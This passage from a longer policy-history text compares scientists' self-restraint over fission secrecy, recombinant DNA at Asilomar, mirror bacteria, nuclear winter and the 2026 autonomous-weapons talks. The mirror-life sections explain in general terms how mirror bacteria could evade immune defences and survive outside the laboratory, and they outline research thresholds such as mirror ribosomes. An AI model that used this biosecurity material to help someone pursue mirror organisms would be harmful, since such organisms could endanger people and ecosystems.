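A secret of this kind fails if a single group reveals it. If ten laboratories each have an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Szilard also had no authority over Joliot-Curie and nothing to offer him in return for the credit he would lose by keeping quiet.

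Secrecy worked better in 1940, once the war had begun. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. American physicists set up a committee to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. German physicists, relying on a flawed measurement of their own, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

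By then the American government had taken charge of the secrecy Szilard wanted, as part of a programme to build the bomb. Szilard had helped to start it by drafting the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt. He feared a German bomb more than an American one, and once he could no longer keep the idea from Germany, he saw no safe alternative to a race.

### The pause of 1974

Biologists faced their own problem with *recombinant DNA*, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed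 a simple way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. This made it clear that many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had postponed.

Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also urged caution about inserting animal DNA into bacteria. Finally, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

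The letter stated that its concern was based on a potential risk, not a proven one. Even so, no biologist is known to have broken the pause. It helped that the people asking were leaders of the field who had experiments of their own to postpone. The request was also narrow, and scientists were due to reconsider it within months, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to withhold their results with no end date.

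### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. Some participants, including Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the pause should simply end. Nobody could measure the risks, and speakers tended to consider other people's experiments more dangerous than their own. On the third evening the lawyers explained that scientists could face lawsuits if their organisms made anyone ill. Berg and the other organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved nearly all of it the next day.

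Participants at the conference replaced the pause with a rule that safeguards should match the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and assigned precautions to each. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms at low air pressure. Biological containment meant working with bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Participants agreed that a few experiments should wait because no existing precautions seemed good enough.

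Two independent safeguards can be very strong together. If one bacterium in a thousand escaped and one escaped bacterium in a hundred million survived, only one in 100 billion would survive outside. Biologists could therefore continue useful work while nobody knew exactly how dangerous it was. But no strain that was weak enough existed yet, and scientists needed more than a year to breed one.

The NIH's advisory committee met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, though many promised to comply. Members of Congress proposed bills that would have covered everyone,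 but many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

Britain and other countries wrote their own rules but did not negotiate a treaty. They probably felt little need for one, since most of the work depended on public money that each government could control, and the danger soon looked smaller than biologists had feared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and continued to do so as researchers gained experience.

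Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for acting quickly on incomplete knowledge and for loosening a rule when the evidence changes. It is a weaker precedent for restraining a technology that really is dangerous, because nobody had to keep up the restraint for long. The absence of an accident doesn't show how much the precautions helped, since there might have been no accident without them.

### Who was not at Asilomar

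Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it, although the questions went well beyond their expertise. The people who would live near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 Harvard University's plan for a new containment laboratory led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hold public hearings and halt the riskier experiments for several months. Scientists had feared that the public would panic, but a panel of residents, mostly without scientific training, studied the question and recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The city adopted these safeguards in 1977.

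The organisers had also kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. They wanted an agreement on laboratory safety in four days, and might not have reached one if they had tried to discuss everything. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force a month later, so it may have seemed that governments had dealt with weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the secret Soviet germ programme was adopting the same techniques and later used them to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which Berg and his colleagues had asked biologists not to do. Safety rules can restrain scientists who want to avoid an accident, but they have little effect on a government that wants the dangerous organism.

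Scientists have often reused Asilomar's name or venue for later meetings, including some on AI, but the closest successor to the recombinant DNA case is in biology.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

A left-hand glove has the same parts as a right-hand glove but will not fit the right hand. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call *chirality*, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms throughout. It does not exist, and it could not evolve from ordinary life, because nearly every part of a cell would have to reverse at once.

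On its own, a mirror bacterium should work just as well as an ordinary one. Its DNA would store the same information in a helix that turned the other way, and its enzymes (the proteins that speed up chemical reactions) would carry out the mirrored reactions. But it would interact differently with other living things, because their molecules recognise one another largely by shape.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain how this could disable an immune system. The body's early defences depend on receptors that recognise common bacterial molecules, almost all of which are chiral. The receptors would mostly fail to recognise the mirror versions, so they would not signal an infection. Antibodies could in principle still attach to a mirror bacterium, since the body can make them in an enormous variety of shapes. But immune cells usually have to cut up a bacterium's proteins and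 display the fragments to produce a strong antibody response, and their enzymes are the wrong shape to cut mirror proteins. The response also depends on the infection signal, which would be missing.

Experiments have already shown some of this, because chemists can make mirror proteins without making a mirror organism. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) report in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that these proteins resist cutting and do not reliably cause the body to produce antibodies. People with rare inherited disorders that leave them without one major part of the immune system suffer severe infections from early life, and at least 40% die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade several parts of the system at once.

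A mirror bacterium would not need the tools ordinary germs use to invade the body. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. A mirror bacterium that the immune system did not clear could harm a person simply by multiplying. Plants and other animals also recognise germs by handed molecules, so the same organism might infect a very wide range of species.

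### Whether it could survive outside

The strongest reason to think that a mirror bacterium would fail is that it could not use most of the sugars that ordinary bacteria live on. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, so it could use them, and *E. coli* can grow on as little as 20 micrograms per litre of a single suitable nutrient. Cooper and Sweere expect the shortage of usable food to slow mirror bacteria down without starving them.

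There would also be fewer things that could kill the mirror bacterium. Viruses called phages kill more bacteria than anything else does, and a phage could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read the phage's genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but could not digest them properly.

A mirror population would grow only if its births exceeded its deaths. Suppose that an ordinary bacterial population in a lake is stable, with births and deaths each equal to 100% of its numbers per day. Predators and phages kill 80%, and causes unrelated to handedness, such as cold, kill the other 20%. A mirror population, with its poorer diet, might have births of only 30%. Without predators or phages, it would still grow by 10% a day and double in about a week. If its diet allowed births of only 15%, it would die out. These numbers are invented, and the real ones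 are unknown and would vary from place to place. But a mirror bacterium would not have to thrive everywhere to do great harm, and evolution would favour any variant that could eat more.

Without building a mirror bacterium, scientists can study how well one would grow on the nutrients in our world. An ordinary bacterium given mirror nutrients faces the same problem as a mirror bacterium given ordinary ones, so researchers can feed mirror nutrients to ordinary bacteria and see how well they grow. Such experiments could replace some of the guesses about food, though they would be harder to arrange for a whole ecosystem.

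The safeguards that satisfied people at Asilomar look much weaker against mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on an artificial nutrient, but somebody else could later remove the dependence. Some existing antibiotics have no handedness and should still kill mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually depend on help from the patient's immune system. Doctors might treat some patients, but nobody could treat all soil and wild animals. An established mirror bacterium would be very hard to remove, so people might have only one chance to contain it.

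### The warning of December 2024

*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists warned against creating mirror life as early as 1992. The European Union, the United States and China still funded projects to create it, some as recently as 2019. *Regenesis*, a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, presented mirror life as a promising form of biology sealed off from natural life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the idea was attractive because, if mirror organisms could not interact with natural life, researchers could experiment with them safely and companies could use them in factories where no virus would infect them.

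The same isolation later became the reason for alarm. An organism that nothing can infect or digest is convenient to grow in a factory tank, but dangerous if it gets into a river. The enthusiasts had considered whether mirror life could attack other organisms, but had paid less attention to whether those organisms could limit its spread.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report that ran to 299 pages, according to The New York Times (2024). Some of them, including Church, had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant biology as well as people who build cells, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not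 extraordinary. They also recommended that funders say publicly that they would not pay for attempts.

This is close to what Haas expected of an epistemic community, whose members should change their position when evidence undermines their beliefs about causes. A scientist who gives up a personal ambition is also more convincing than one who asks others to give up theirs. But most of the 38 made only a modest sacrifice, because the work they renounced was at least a decade from success and they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

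The usual estimate is that scientists could create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Two of the warning's 38 signatories gave that range in Think Global Health, a website on health policy, and RAND, an American research institute, repeated it in November 2026 in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. The two estimates are not independent, since Matthew Nicotra co-wrote the guide and also signed the warning. Nobody has yet assembled a living cell of either handedness from non-living parts, so there is little experience to base a date on. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring the date forward.

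### Two years of meetings

Governments began asking questions almost at once. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on how to detect mirror organisms, quotes a note from the meeting's records that many of the risks would remain poorly understood unless somebody created mirror life. This is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the experiment needed to understand the risks might itself cause the disaster. That assessment may be too pessimistic, because researchers can learn a lot from mirror molecules alone.

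Several of the 38 set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. Scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the DNA conference. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on international governance in May. Scientists met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where they tried to work out which research to restrict. Cuéllar and colleagues report that hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers at the Asilomar and Paris meetings agreed that safeguards were needed.

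Attendance at such meetings is weak evidence of agreement, because people who think the danger is absurd are less likely to come. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety provided better evidence in 2025, when it examined the analysis independently and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary moratorium the same year.

In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board published a brief on mirror life. Ireland quotes its conclusion that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board warned that further progress could make the work cheaper and allow more people to attempt it. The World Health Organization also issued an explainer. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about biological risks, also reported that the British government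 had committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions. In July the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was preparing another meeting with the National University of Singapore.

The most interesting diplomatic step was an unofficial joint call by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association for national and international frameworks against mirror life. The two organisations also reaffirmed that such organisms "should never be created". This is track-two diplomacy of the kind Pugwash practised, and it gives officials in two rival countries a text that neither government has to defend as its own.

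None of these steps binds a state. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to make a mirror bacterium as a weapon, since it covers biological agents whatever their origin. But it permits peaceful research, and the first mirror bacterium would probably come from such research. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes that scientists and security experts set limits on research in coordination with the convention's support unit and the World Health Organization. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a code for funders is likely to come sooner than a new rule under the convention.

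### Where to draw the line

Few scientists want to build a mirror bacterium, so a ban would be easy to accept. It is harder to decide how far short of building one research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Drugs made from them could last longer and provoke fewer immune reactions. Far more biologists want to build an ordinary cell from scratch than a mirror bacterium, and they are trying to do so to understand how life works.

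If biologists learned to assemble an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, and chemists learned to make mirror versions of those parts, somebody could use the same method to assemble a mirror bacterium. Neither group would need to intend any harm. A rule against trying to make mirror life would not cover most of the work that made it possible.

Adamala and colleagues propose that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of the mirror proteins that a cell needs. They also suggest monitoring sales of short mirror DNA and RNA strands and of mirror nucleosides, the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They want no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins or on most research into synthetic cells.

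The limits that Adamala and colleagues describe may not be enough, because a laboratory could stay within them and still build a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome is neither a whole genome nor a full set of proteins, but a working one would remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. It would also help drug research by making mirror proteins far easier to produce, especially the large ones that chemists now find hardest to make. Chemists have not yet made a mirror ribosome, although they have made a mirror version of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

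Drawing the line earlier is safer but gives up more useful research, and the people who best understand that loss may have an interest in exaggerating it. Cuéllar and colleagues raise this concern about scientists whose own work the line might rule out, and want ethicists, industry and civil society to help decide where to draw it. Their advice avoids the mistake for which Kennedy criticised Asilomar, but it could slow the decision, since more groups would have to agree on a question that specialists have not settled.

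Compliance with limits on mirror life might be easier to check than for the rest of synthetic biology, which Vaynman and Volpe put in their "dead zone". The building blocks of mirror DNA have few uses today, so a large order would stand out. That advantage will shrink if mirror drugs become common, which is a reason to set up monitoring before they do.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, put that question to several experts. One answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, accepted that a mirror bacterium might escape biological recognition, but thought that making a living one would require an enormous leap. Scientists would have to make enzymes, membranes and a whole metabolism in mirror form and get them to work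 together. Nobody knows whether the result would be stable or competitive outside a laboratory.

The 38 scientists agree with much of this. They also think that a mirror bacterium would be more complex than anything bioengineers have built, and they accept that their analysis is uncertain. But the fact that mirror life is still far off can be a reason to act now, while no laboratory or company has anything to lose from a ban. If the doubters are right and nobody ever manages to build mirror life, a ban will have been unnecessary but will have done almost no harm.

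Robinson's doubt about survival outside the laboratory matters more. If mirror bacteria would starve in nature or lose out to ordinary ones, much of the case for restricting ribosomes and other useful parts disappears. Cooper and Sweere take the possibility seriously, but they are not neutral, since Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. More independent teams should test the claims about nutrition and immunity. *Confronting risks of mirror life* invited such scrutiny.

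Other scientists think the discussion has been one-sided. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that it has concentrated on the dangers, and that mirror bacteria also offer exciting opportunities. For example, they might make mirror drugs cheaply. Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make these molecules in other ways. This is true of small molecules, but it may not remain an adequate answer if large mirror proteins turn out to be valuable and chemical synthesis stays expensive.

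### When governments take up a field's restraint

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could do the work?** | A few groups in rival countries | Dozens of laboratories, soon many more | Nobody yet |
| **What would scientists give up?** | Credit for a major discovery | A great deal, if the pause had lasted | Little, unless the limits reach useful mirror molecules |
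| **Were armed forces interested?** | Yes, once they understood it | In the Soviet Union, secretly | No known programme |
| **Did experts agree?** | Not until the war | On a pause, less on the size of the risk | Largely, though some doubt the danger |
| **What did governments do?** | Imposed secrecy and built the bomb | Set conditions on funding, without a treaty | Sought advice and promised to discuss it |

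The number of actors alone cannot explain these outcomes. Fewer groups could study fission in 1939 than could splice genes in 1974, yet it was the physicists whose restraint collapsed. One refusal could ruin the secrecy they were asking for, because once Joliot-Curie published, every government could read the result. If a biologist had broken the pause in 1974, the others would still have had good reason to keep pausing their own experiments. Mirror life is more like fission in this respect, because one escaped organism could be enough to cause a disaster.

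Military interest did more damage to scientists' restraint. Szilard's colleagues could not rely on restraint while Germany might be working on a bomb, and Asilomar had no effect on the Soviet germ programme. A mirror bacterium looks like a poor weapon because a state that released one would probably infect its own people and crops, but the Soviet Union prepared to use some ordinary germs despite the same risk. Researchers working in secret might also want to build a mirror bacterium to study defences against it. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that any work on countermeasures be open and international, and that it be done without making the organism.

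The biologists of 1974 had large benefits to lose, and they succeeded partly by asking for a short pause and then replacing it with rules that let most work continue. This approach may work for research related to mirror bacteria, though not for creating the bacteria if critics are right that no containment is good enough. Funders could let laboratories make single mirror proteins freely, require a review before anyone built a mirror ribosome, and refuse to pay for a mirror genome.

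Experts' agreement mattered most when they took it to someone who could enforce it. The 1974 letter asked the NIH, which funded much of the research, to take specific steps. Szilard had no such funder to turn to until the US government wanted the bomb. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" also appealed to funders, who should be powerful for now because few laboratories could spend hundreds of millions of dollars without one. But a single willing funder would be enough for the work to go ahead, so the largest agencies in the United States, China and Europe would all have to refuse. They could match one another's announcements before any of their governments signed a treaty.

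Governments have been slower to act on mirror life than the NIH was on recombinant DNA, even though a ban would require scientists to give up much less. Berg's colleagues could have done their experiments the following week, and they wanted to get back to work. Nobody is waiting for permission to build a mirror bacterium, so a minister who leaves the question to a successor risks little. That indifference also makes a ban easier to adopt now, but it may end once a company needs a mirror ribosome.

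## Taking a warning to the public: nuclear winter and autonomous weapons

Scientists who advise governments in private need an official who wants their advice. If ministers have already made up their minds, or can leave the question to their successors without consequences for themselves, good advice may achieve nothing. Experts can then take the warning to the public and hope that voters and journalists will make it harder to ignore.

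The Chicago physicists took their warning to the public after the Franck Report failed to persuade the War Department. In late 1945 they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic energy. Congress created a civilian commission instead. Many of the physicists cared more about international control, but public pressure at home helped much less with that because American voters had no influence over Stalin.

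### How a new norm spreads

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how a person or state ought to behave. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a new norm spreads among states, starting with advocates they call norm entrepreneurs. One example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had seen the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to keeping captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, and had to be persuaded to give them up. Dunant and his colleagues worked through an organisation they had founded for the purpose, which became the ICRC.

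If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. These later governments join because their peers have and they want to look respectable, even if nobody at home is asking them to. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it.

Women's suffrage spread this way. It took campaigners from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in twenty countries, and no country granted it in that period without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Some 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, several without such pressure.

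Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. They added that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A hundred governments could renounce a weapon they have never owned without making anyone much safer. The theory also draws mainly on campaigns that succeeded, so it is better at describing a successful campaign than at predicting which campaigns will succeed.

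### The nuclear winter warning of 1983

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, and that earlier studies had overlooked the smoke. Five American scientists, including Richard Turco and the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated how the smoke would affect the climate. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the air, leaving the ground below dark and cold. Soot that rose above the rain clouds could stay up for months, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

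In their model, a war of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) cooled the land to between −15°C and −25°C. The team thought that exploding about 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, over cities might cause months of frost, even in summer. Turco named the effect *nuclear winter*.

About a hundred scientists examined the work at a private meeting in April 1983. Sagan, known to millions from the television series *Cosmos*, then announced the results on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A public conference opened in Washington the next day, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. On 20 November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan joined the televised discussion afterward. The scientific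 paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, so the public heard the conclusion almost eight weeks before most scientists could read the full calculation.

In an article in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan also argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter. He put that level at perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the superpowers had tens of thousands.

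### What later models changed

The 1983 model was one-dimensional. It simulated a single column of air, without winds, seasons or geography. The team acknowledged that heat stored in the oceans would warm the coasts, but could not calculate the effect properly. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had used a three-dimensional model, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be more like autumn than winter. They thought the chance of the most apocalyptic outcomes was vanishingly low.

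Sagan, Turco and their colleagues revised their estimate in 1990. They now expected a summer war to cool land in the northern middle latitudes by 10 to 20°C on average, rather than the roughly 30 to 40°C implied by the 1983 figures.

A cooling of 10°C in July would still ruin the harvest. In 1985 an international study by about 300 scientists concluded that hunger after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. In newer climate models the soot stays in the upper atmosphere for years, which makes the danger look worse again in some ways. In 2022 one research group estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Others doubt that so much soot would rise so high, and researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found far less soot at that height when they simulated a war between India and Pakistan. Sagan's team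 was right that the climate was a serious danger, but overestimated how precisely it could describe that danger.

The early publicity made the revision look like a retreat. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that the field had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. Sagan further damaged the field's credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait and he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf but mostly stayed low, and Sagan later admitted the mistake.

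### Did the leaders listen?

Remarks by both superpower leaders suggest that the warning reached them. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, President Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He mentioned the summer of 1816, when a volcanic eruption brought snow in July. Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

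This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", more than a year before the nuclear winter findings were announced. He saw *The Day After* at a private screening three weeks before Sagan's article and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Gorbachev was speaking fifteen years after taking office, and Chernobyl had given him another reason to fear radiation and fallout.

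The American government also found the warning consistent with its existing policies. In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that this made deterrence and missile defence more important. Neither government adopted Sagan's threshold as a target.

The case that nuclear winter influenced weapons policy would be stronger if historians found a Soviet or American official who changed position on weapons after hearing about it. Without that evidence, it probably just gave leaders another way to explain a fear they already had. It may have mattered more to countries that had expected to stay out of a nuclear war, because they learned that the effects would reach them anyway.

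### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a treaty before armies used the weapons, as the ICRC had for blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch and several other groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. The name turned an obscure question about targeting software into something people could picture, which is what Finnemore and Sikkink expect advocates to do. The campaign had no victims to show yet, although Project Ploughshares notes that humanitarian campaigns normally depend on making victims visible. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, gave the UN secretary-general a petition made up of a million photographed faces.

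Governments took up the subject quickly. The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal group of government experts.

AI researchers joined the public warnings about autonomous weapons in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind signed it, as did, eventually, several thousand AI and robotics researchers. They warned that the weapons could be feasible within years and would be a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, the signatories argued that any major power that built them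 would start an arms race and that they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, did not want to build weapons, and they feared that a public backlash would hurt the rest of their field. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

By 2022 most states wanted new binding rules, according to a report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. A growing number favoured two tiers, with a ban on the least acceptable weapons and limits on the others. A few states that were developing the weapons had prevented negotiations. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW's members responded by giving the expert group ten days of meetings a year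 and telling it to report, by consensus, to a review conference in November 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), this tied the CCW to low ambition for three years.

### The weapons arrive before the treaty

The technology continued to develop while the expert group met. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published that August, described autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave a more cautious account, reporting activists' view that armies had used drones able to strike by themselves in some instances but not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described people as still in control "for now", though very remotely.

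Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The ICRC counts as autonomous any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which would include some automatic guns that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades. In news reports, the term tends to mean a drone that kills a person without a human deciding that it should. Outside observers also have difficulty telling whether a drone had an operator when it struck. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a drone capable of attacking without an operator, but they did not establish that it had done so.

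The war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want such drones. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its target alone does not need the link. A treaty signed in 2026 could therefore not have come before the first use of these drones, but it could still have come before what the 2015 signatories feared, which was cheap weapons available to everyone.

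### Why some governments oppose a treaty

The American government's stated reason is that the existing laws of war are enough. These already require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines, and that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. American officials have also argued for years that more precise machines could reduce civilian deaths. According to the legal news site Jurist, Russia adds that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

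Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war assume that a person makes the decision. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that a commander remains accountable but that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". If a drone kills a family because of an unforeseen error, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer broke any rule.

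Governments also have reasons to resist limits on autonomous weapons that they state less often. A state that expects to be good at making these weapons has less reason to give them up. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. A rival's promise would also be hard to check, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

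In early September, the opponents cut safeguards from the expert group's draft report, which the ICRC had judged a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, describes about fifteen hours of closed talks between diplomats. The United States and Russia each brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that users consider ethics. They also removed a duty for people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. This last deletion is hard to reconcile with the argument that existing law is enough, because a state confident that its soldiers already had to check their targets would lose little by writing the duty down.

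### Geneva, 16–21 November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the review conference start negotiations on a binding protocol. A clear majority backed finishing one by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it done within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

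Diplomats expected trouble over procedure. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would probably object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and the delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

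*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then weakened with each draft. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the tone of the piece deserves more caution than its account of the successive drafts.

| When | Wording on the table | What states would have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty text by a deadline |
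| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, since all the main terms were in brackets, which mark disputed words |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law | A binding form with little new law in it |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A mixture, in unknown proportions |
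| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Real negotiations, with the legal status left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drafting, with neither the content nor the legal status decided |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said Moscow had sent no instructions to accept any negotiations. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 in the morning. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the CCW's members will then decide whether it should be binding.

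Other states besides Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two European diplomats who named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. These middle positions made it easier to present each weaker draft as a compromise.

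### How one refusal shaped the text

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%.

The rule also changes what the supporters ask for. Suppose they value a treaty mandate at 10, a vague mandate at 2 and no mandate at 0, while one opponent values a treaty mandate at −5 and the other two outcomes at 0. The opponent will block the treaty mandate, and the supporters will then accept the vague one because it is better than nothing. This happened in the last hours in Geneva. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries in favour of rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Unlike Russia, they thought they could not accept a failed conference.

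A ban can pass even when it requires consensus. The ban on blinding lasers did so under the same convention, but only after campaigners had helped change American policy. In 2026, the American position on autonomous weapons had hardened over the preceding six months.

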